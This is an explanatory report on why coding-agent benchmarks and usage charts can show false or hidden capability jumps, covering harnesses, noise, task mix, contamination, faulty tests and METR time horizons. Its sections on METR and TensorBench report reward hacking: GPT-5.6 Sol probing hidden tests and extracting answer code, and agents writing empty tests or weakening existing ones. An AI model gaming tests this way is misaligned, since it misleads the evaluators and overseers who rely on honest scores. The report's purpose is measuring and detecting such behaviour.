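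The way people use a coding agent can change without a new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Other likely causes are users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

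### When Claude Code got worse

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in its products, mainly in Claude Code. The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
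| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users could raise the setting again, but most didn't.

The deletion fault came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to its reasons for an edit in later turns. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

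Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, concluded that the models themselves had not caused the problems. He had left 11 sessions idle and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. The bug would have affected him far more than someone who finishes every session in one sitting.

The third change was an instruction to the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

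On a chart of customers' sessions, these faults could have caused a dip in March and a recovery in April. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, so a reader would naturally have credited it with the recovery. By 23 April its default effort was also "xhigh", while older models ran at "high". Anyone comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 as it ran in March would have been measuring the change from medium effort to a higher setting as well as the change in model.

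The effect on the June chart is less clear because it covers only Anthropic's staff. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code, and internal use did not reproduce the problems at first, which suggests that the faults had little effect on the chart. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, at about the time the chart begins. Those bugs could have made the chart's starting point slightly too low, but they could not have lowered the November figure from which Anthropic measures its 50-point gain.

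Even when nothing breaks, a release usually changes both the model and the harness. Anthropic spends time optimising the harness before every release, and it started tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the launch. This is sensible because each model behaves a little differently, but it means a jump at a release reflects both the new model and the harness adapted for it.

### How far a harness can move a score

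Changing the harness can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang et al., 2026) tested five models on 70 web-application problems, running each model in two harnesses, OpenHands and OpenCode. An application counted as a success only if all its core functions worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate was about 12 percentage points higher in OpenHands than in OpenCode, while GLM-5.3's was 9 points lower. GLM-5.3 ranked second among the five models in OpenCode and last in OpenHands.

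Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in a minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. This gap of almost 29 points is nearly double the largest effect that Epoch AI reported on the same benchmark. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in the elaborate one. It may have done slightly better in the elaborate harness because it had trained there.

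Letting a model run and revise its code doesn't always help either. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 engineering programs to write. They compared answers written in a single pass with answers written in two harnesses that let the model test its work. With one harness, Claude Opus 5's chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. But the gains varied between models and harnesses, and some results got worse.

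A harness change could therefore produce a jump of 10 points or more, particularly if the old harness suited the model badly. It is less likely to explain a large jump in a mature product such as Claude Code, which Anthropic had already tuned for the previous model. A new feature that affects only difficult work, such as better handling of long sessions, could still raise the line for open-ended tasks without changing the line for trivial ones.

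### The computer matters too

An agent also needs memory and processing power to install software and run tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how these resources affect success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout. It compared six configurations, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

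Part of the reason is that strict limits shut down some attempts after a brief spike in memory use. These infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits. But many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so the success rate barely changed up to about three times the recommended resources. Beyond that, it rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use approaches that needed more memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data science tools and ran out of memory before writing any code, while other models chose a solution that needed less memory.

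The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of gaps under 3 points between agents unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Its engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but didn't measure this formally.

Infrastructure difficulties can slightly change the set of tasks an agent is tested on, even when the benchmark is fixed. Epoch AI reports that such difficulties led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two of its models. If an agent solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 67%.

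### Luck

In JoyFrontBench, Qiao and colleagues ran each model on each problem three times in OpenHands. On average, 48.6% of the model–problem pairs had both a success and a failure. The share was 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for Kimi K3, although their overall success rates were only a percentage point apart.

Much of the variation between runs cancels out in an average. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one set-up five times on 32 test cases, and half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. But the overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only about 1 point between runs.

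Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times on 500 problems. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always pick the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead the agent to a different solution.

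Repeated runs can diverge at more points in a complex task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found the most variation between runs on tasks that involve several applications and the least on simple operations. On one complex task, the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679.

A live-session chart has a further source of chance, because each period contains a different sample of tasks. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ independent sessions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

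margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This already includes the chance that an agent would have done better or worse on a second attempt. With both rates near 50%, the margins are:

| Sessions per model | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many sessions.

The formula gives too small a margin if sessions are related. An engineer who spends a week on one stubborn fault may produce ten failures in a row. Suppose the 100 sessions for each model come from ten engineers with ten sessions each, and the correlation between sessions by the same engineer is 0.2. The margin then grows from 14 points to about 23.

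Readers also tend to look at the most dramatic part of a chart. Anthropic's chart has four lines and six labels, so there are 20 changes from one label to the next. Even if nothing had changed and the 20 comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would exceed its 95% margin. A change that exceeds its margin is probably smaller than it looks. With 100 sessions per model and a true gain of 5 points, a measured gain has to reach about 14 points to exceed the margin, which is nearly three times the true gain.

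### Putting both models on the same task mix

Applying both models' success rates to the same task mix corrects for a composition change. In the example at the start of this section, applying April's success rates to March's mix gives 20%, the same as March's figure, so the jump disappears.

Suppose instead that a new model had arrived in April and solved 65% of the easier tasks and 40% of the harder ones. The chart would show a rise of 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Reweighting gives smaller gains:

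| Task mix | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own sessions | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| March mix for both | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| April mix for both | 50% | 60% | 10 |

Both reweighted gains are correct. The new model improved most on harder tasks, so it helps more with the team's March work than with its April work. A company that publishes only one gain should state which task mix it used.

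The rise can also be split into two parts that add up to the total. The mix part comes from changes in the shares of tasks, and the within-class part comes from changes in success on tasks of the same kind:

mix part = sum of (change in share × average of the two success rates)

within-class part = sum of (change in success rate × average of the two shares)

For the new model, the easier tasks' share rose by 0.6 and their success rate averaged 62.5%, which adds 37.5 points. The harder tasks' share fell by 0.6 and their success rate averaged 25%, which subtracts 15 points. The mix part is therefore 22.5 points. Success rose by 5 points on easier tasks and 30 on harder ones, and each kind made up half of the tasks on average, so the within-class part is 2.5 + 15 = 17.5 points. More than half of the 40-point jump came from the change in tasks. In the original example, where the model stayed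 the same, the mix part is 30 points and the within-class part is zero.

Anthropic compared the success rates of newer and longstanding users. The gap was about 5 points overall but about 3 among people doing the same task, so differences in the tasks they chose accounted for about 2 points of it.

Reweighting only works if the company has recorded what makes tasks easier or harder within each class, ideally from the opening request. It also makes estimates from small samples noisier. If the new model's figures came from 100 sessions in April, only 20 would be harder tasks, but those 20 would make up 80% of the result after reweighting to March's mix. The margin of error on the model's success rate would grow from about 10 percentage points to 17.

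The same calculation can adjust for novices and experts, or for versions of the harness, as long as both models have sessions in every group. If the old model never ran in the new harness, it has no sessions there to reweight. The company would have to keep the old model available for a few weeks after the release, run both models in the same harness, and assign sessions to them at random. Both models would then have the same mix of users and tasks, apart from chance, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

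## Fixed benchmarks as a check, and their faults

A company that can't run its old and new models side by side on live work can give both the same fixed benchmark. The task mix never changes, so it can't account for any of a rise in the score. Users also can't affect the score by moving on to easier projects between releases or by no longer checking the agent's work.

Testing both models on the same tasks also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a new model passes 15 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one passed. The gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5. If the models had run on separate samples of 100 tasks each, the margin would have been about 14, because one sample might have been harder than the other.

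### A benchmark split into six classes

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks and split the results by class. The tasks involve Scorch, an open-source program for computing with tensors, the grids of numbers used in machine learning, and nearly all ask for a new feature. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, passed 64.8% of them, compared with 42.7% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, passed 58.8%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-5.4.

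| Kind of change | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing functions (API) | 99 | 49.5% | 61.6% | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Optimising the order of calculations (Scheduler) | 37 | 24.3% | 73.0% | 27.0% | 51.4% |
| Caching and memory (Runtime) | 28 | 39.3% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Ways of storing tensors (Format) | 20 | 40.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| The compiler's internal representation (IR) | 8 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
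| Generating machine-specific code (Codegen) | 7 | 57.1% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 57.1% |

Opus 4.7 scored 55 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Format and 49 points higher on Scheduler, and those two classes account for 29 of the 44 extra tasks it passed. On Runtime it passed only one more task, although Opus 4.6 had passed about 40% of the tasks in both Runtime and Format. The S-curve can't explain that difference, because a uniform gain in ability should raise two classes that start at the same level by about the same amount. So one release can raise one class far more than another even when the tasks stay the same.

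GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern. It completed seven more Runtime tasks than GPT-5.4 but only one more Format task, so the Format tasks had not become easy for every new model.

We can learn very little from the smallest classes. GPT-5.5's 43-point rise on Codegen comes from three of the seven tasks, and Opus 4.7's 14-point rise there comes from one. Even for Format, with 20 tasks, the margin of error is over 20 points, though a 55-point gain is well outside it. Each agent tried each task only once, so a second run would change some of these figures.

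The jump also appears when tasks are sorted by description length. On the quarter with the longest descriptions, Opus 4.7 passed 74% of tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 42%. On the next longest quarter, the gap was only 8 points. The longest descriptions set out a design over several paragraphs, so these tasks are nearly the opposite of Anthropic's open-ended class. A benchmark can therefore confirm a sudden gain on difficult work without testing the kind of difficulty that a live chart measures.

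### Tests written by the agent

To pass a TensorBench task, an agent's code must pass the project's existing tests and the tests the agent wrote for its new feature. There are no hidden tests for the feature, so an agent could pass with bad code by writing tests that check nothing. An agent that writes thorough tests can also fail because those tests expose its mistakes. The instructions told agents not to run the tests, so they had to get both the code and the tests right without checking. In 69% of Opus 4.7's failed attempts, the code passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written.

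Yan and Kjolstad used two judge models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to audit all 1,393 attempts. The audit checked for added tests that ignored the requested feature or would pass whatever the code did, existing tests that had been weakened, and patches that changed nothing of substance. The overall rate of such behaviour was at most 1.5% for five of the seven agents. It was 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for Qwen3-Coder, mostly because of empty tests.

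The audit makes empty tests an unlikely explanation for the gains of the Claude and GPT agents. It doesn't establish that their features work, because the judges weren't asked to decide that. An agent that misreads a request will also probably write a test that repeats the mistake. The existing tests give firmer evidence, since the agent didn't write them. Opus 4.6 broke at least one existing test in 27% of its attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 16%.

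### Answers in the training data

A model trained on a benchmark's problems and solutions can score well by reproducing them. This is called contamination. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its problems come from public projects that many AI companies use as training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three could reproduce the original fix for some problems, and Gemini did so for one when given only its ID.

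GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark. The best published score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination may not have caused the whole rise, since older models may have remembered some answers too. OpenAI found evidence that exposure helps but didn't estimate how many points it adds.

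Contamination creates a jump when a new model was trained on the benchmark's answers and its predecessor wasn't. If both were trained on them, both scores are too high and there is less room for a real improvement to show.

Comparing results on public and private tasks can help detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark's tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% time horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public tasks on AI research engineering. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did.

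This looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising code, so METR considers the scores legitimate. Even if the scores are legitimate, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the model's time horizon.

### Tests that reject correct code

In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

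The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test tries to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the problem description, so a correct fix with any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original code change fixed three bugs, but the agent was told about only one.

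If a share f of the tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass, and the faults are spread evenly, the benchmark shows:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − f)

With 30% faulty tests, even a perfect agent scores 70%. The faults also make every rise look smaller than it is, and repairing them raises every model's score, with the largest increase for the strongest model. In this invented example, the repair comes between two releases:

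| Tests used | Old model | New model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests for both | 42% | 63% | 21 |
| Repaired tests for both | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Faulty for the old model, repaired for the new | 42% | 90% | 48 |

Faulty tests hide part of a real jump when both models are scored on them. Repairing the tests creates a false jump if the new model's score on the repaired tests is compared with the old model's score on the faulty ones. If the faults are mostly in the hardest class of problems, as the selection of the 138 problems suggests, scores in that class will also rise the most after a repair.

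In practice, models can sometimes pass faulty tests. If the 82 problems had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 84% on SWE-bench Verified, yet Kaliaperumal gives an independently measured score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. If that test used the original 500 problems, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. If a model remembers the missing details, its score can jump on the hard class and barely change on the easy class. Recalling half of the 82 would add about 30 points on the 138 hard problems but only about 8 on the whole benchmark.

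OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final check by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

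Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. When the tests cover too little of the requested feature, an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the pipeline's figure was 4.1%. Such tests can create a jump when a new model starts producing nearly complete solutions. They can also hide a later jump, because a model that finishes the job gets no extra credit.

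### Three time horizons for one model

An agent can also pass by exploiting the test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions for one task to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

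| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the first figure with the roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model several months older. By that rule there was no jump, but if cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6's horizon is more than twenty times as long as Opus 4.6's.

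Each rule for scoring cheats has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something the user didn't want. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. On a chart that groups tasks by length, the choice of rule would affect the longest group most.

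METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Undetected cheating therefore creates a jump in the score, and strict scoring can hide a real jump. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs. The amount of cheating may also depend on how the instructions are worded, so slightly rewording a prompt could change the score.

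### Too few long tasks

A benchmark hides jumps once models pass nearly all of its tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, points out that Opus 4.6 passes 98% of METR's 82 tasks under four minutes, so those tasks provide almost no information about how much better the next model is.

Occasional failures on easy tasks can distort a model's time horizon by making it longer. The failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When a METR researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

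There are too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a chart grouped those five tasks into their own class, solving one more would raise the line by 20 percentage points.

It is also uncertain how long the longest tasks take. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A month after enlarging the suite, METR (2026) described it in a February progress report as nearly saturated.

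### When the benchmark itself changes

Adding harder tasks solves one problem but makes the new results no longer comparable with the old ones. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Revising even a fixed benchmark can therefore change its composition.

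A mistake in the calculation can have a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's method included a term that made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it exaggerated progress. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A reader who compares an uncorrected value with a later, corrected one could miss part of a real rise.

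The overall trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects every model equally cancels out when two models are compared, but one that mainly affects long tasks could easily look like a jump at the newest model.

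### What a sound comparison needs

The tasks should be new to every model in the comparison, and the testers should run the old and new models in the same harness with the same version of the tests. Each model should attempt each task several times. The testers should report the success rate and the number of tasks for each class, and ideally the result for every task, so that readers can count the ones that changed.

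Public leaderboards often fall short of this. Epoch AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench lists each model only with its best-scoring harness. A popular model submitted in ten harnesses therefore has more chances of a lucky score than an unpopular one, which may have been submitted in only one.

Some newer benchmarks come closer to real engineering work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, published by the data company Snowflake in autumn 2026, introduces SnowPR, a set of 65 code changes that Snowflake's engineers had already made, nearly all in the company's own huge codebase. Hidden tests determine whether an agent passes. Agents passed 55% of trials on changes involving both Java and C++, compared with 80% on changes involving Java alone.

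| Benchmark | Unseen tasks | Older models rerun | Attempts per task | Results by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorBench | Newly written, now public | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| SnowPR | Company's own code | Not in the main comparison | 3 | Some |
| METR's January 2026 suite | About 85% private | 14 of 33 | Usually 6 to 8 | By task length |

SnowPR mainly compares harnesses running the same models, so it doesn't show how much a new model release adds. Snowflake also makes one of the agents it tested. That agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, which leaves little room for a future jump on that measure.

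METR couldn't rerun some of its older models because they were no longer available.

None of these three benchmarks tests problems where success is hard to define. METR began to address this in November with a new set of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none of them useful.

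That result seems hard to reconcile with the 76% success rate on Anthropic's open-ended tasks, but judging whether a new evaluation is useful takes expert judgment, while checking that training jobs have stopped crashing does not.

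## Whether other measures jumped with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the most likely source of any sudden jump in the open-ended line on Anthropic's June chart. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and gave it only to a small group of technology and cybersecurity companies. If Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors, its scores should also have jumped on tests that don't depend on what Anthropic's staff were working on that spring.

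Most of those scores rose. Whether the rise was unusual depends largely on whether the comparison is with earlier Claude models or with the best models from every company.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measurements are the most independent, because METR chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

| Model | Announced | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes, before the March 2026 correction |
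| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The Decoder gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview as 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, as usual, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 17 by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. "At least 16 hours" is therefore consistent with no jump. But 55 hours would mean nearly nine months of progress in two, and 8.5 hours would mean that Mythos Preview had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6.

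METR can't narrow this down with its current tasks, because few of them are long enough. The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) fitted a range of reasonable alternatives to Opus 4.6's results, and the model's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, which is more than the factor of 1.33 between 12 hours and 16. The longest tasks are also probably shorter than METR's figures suggest, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the paper couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

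If METR's figures contain a visible step, it is at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.2 to 2.8 times as long as Opus 4.5's, depending on how much the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure. About ten weeks of ordinary progress would have made the horizon 1.5 times as long. However, on METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over 7 hours, which is close to the trend.

Other people tried to predict Mythos Preview's horizon from its benchmark scores. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared METR's horizons for 19 models with their combined scores on many benchmarks and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter used scores on SWE-bench Verified alone and got 34.4 hours. The same method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours, half of METR's figure. Another commenter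 calculated that a rise from 6 to 34.4 hours would mean the horizon had doubled every 24 days.

The person who devised the conversion had never published it, because nobody knew the highest score a model could fairly reach on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, and for scores near the maximum, a small error in estimating that maximum greatly changes the calculated horizon.

### Many benchmarks in one score

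A capability index avoids relying on one benchmark by combining many of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, published by Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, the exam-design method behind the log-odds test described earlier. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score of the model on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

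A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because the benchmarks it was tested on link it to models that were tested on others.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, the same two models should score 98.2% and 99.3%. Their capabilities are just as far apart, but their scores differ by only 1.1 percentage points, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. An index can therefore place a new model accurately only if some of its benchmarks are hard for that model.

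Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its announcement. This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

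### Where to bend the line

Until early 2026, the index scores of Anthropic's best models rose along a nearly straight line. Mythos Preview scored above that line. To measure the change, Anthropic fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, called the break point, and divided the later growth rate by the earlier one.

With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Both calculations use the same models and scores.

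The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an index grows by 15 points a year and a new model lands 6 points above the line. If the later line starts where the earlier one ends and runs straight to the new model, then:

growth ratio = 1 + J / (g × T)

J is the distance above the old line, g is the old growth rate, and T is the time in years from the break point to the new model.

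| Break point before the new model | Growth after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51 points a year | 3.4 |
| 4.5 months | 31 points a year | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 21 points a year | 1.4 |

One 6-point jump can make growth look 1.4 or 3.4 times as fast. A ratio of 4.28 is therefore a poor guide to how fast later models will improve, because it treats a single gain as a rate that will continue. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the faster growth will last.

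The ratio also depends on the announcement date. If the company in the example had published the same model a month later, the break point would be three months back and the ratio would be 2.3 instead of 3.4. The model's lead over the old trend line is a better measure to report. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months.

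### A jump for Claude or for AI?

Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, and Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of earlier Claude models. The May 2026 blog post *How good is Mythos?* estimates where Mythos Preview would fall on Epoch AI's public index, which includes models from every major company. The estimate is only about one month ahead of the field, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to almost four months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding several other benchmarks raised the estimate to two months.

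Both answers can be right because Anthropic's earlier models were behind other companies' models on some skills. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. That was far above any earlier Claude model's score, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached 95% in March.

Part of the lead over other models may also come from the dates. The post uses the general release date for every other model, but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had no general release. Companies often have a strong model for weeks or months before they sell it. Memorised answers may also have contributed to the lead. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, by ten months, and must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI had found faulty in that benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead,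 Anthropic estimated even more memorisation using its own detector. Anthropic says memorisation isn't the main reason for the gains.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Mythos Preview with the whole field in reply to excited reactions to METR's result in May. He cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam showing Mythos Preview not far off the trend on the ECI. The estimates in *How good is Mythos?* support this point.

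Marcus's other objections are mostly about how much the METR result matters. He calls a 50% success rate a low bar, points out that METR tests only software tasks, and suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters. These are good reasons not to read "16 hours" as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. They aren't evidence for or against a large improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Marcus himself thinks Mythos Preview is "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

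He also argues that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at an 80% success rate. This is true, but the 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the choice of curve. METR says other reasonable curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models.

Earlier Claude models are the relevant comparison for the June chart, because every session on it ran on a Claude model. To judge whether AI progress sped up in April 2026, the relevant comparison is with models from the whole field, and the trend line's starting date still matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, two years before Mythos Preview. A trend line that included much older models would therefore be too shallow and make any recent model look exceptional.

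### Two answers on cybersecurity

Two analyses of cybersecurity tests gave very different estimates of Mythos Preview's lead. In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled several tests and put the model less than a month ahead of the trend across companies, level with GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put it seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

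Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial network, for example, every model had failed at first, but the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Second, models were already scoring close to the maximum on several of the older tests, while newer, harder tests separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

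METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, using a suite with very few tasks at the model's level. Its estimate could therefore be too low for the model that Anthropic announced.

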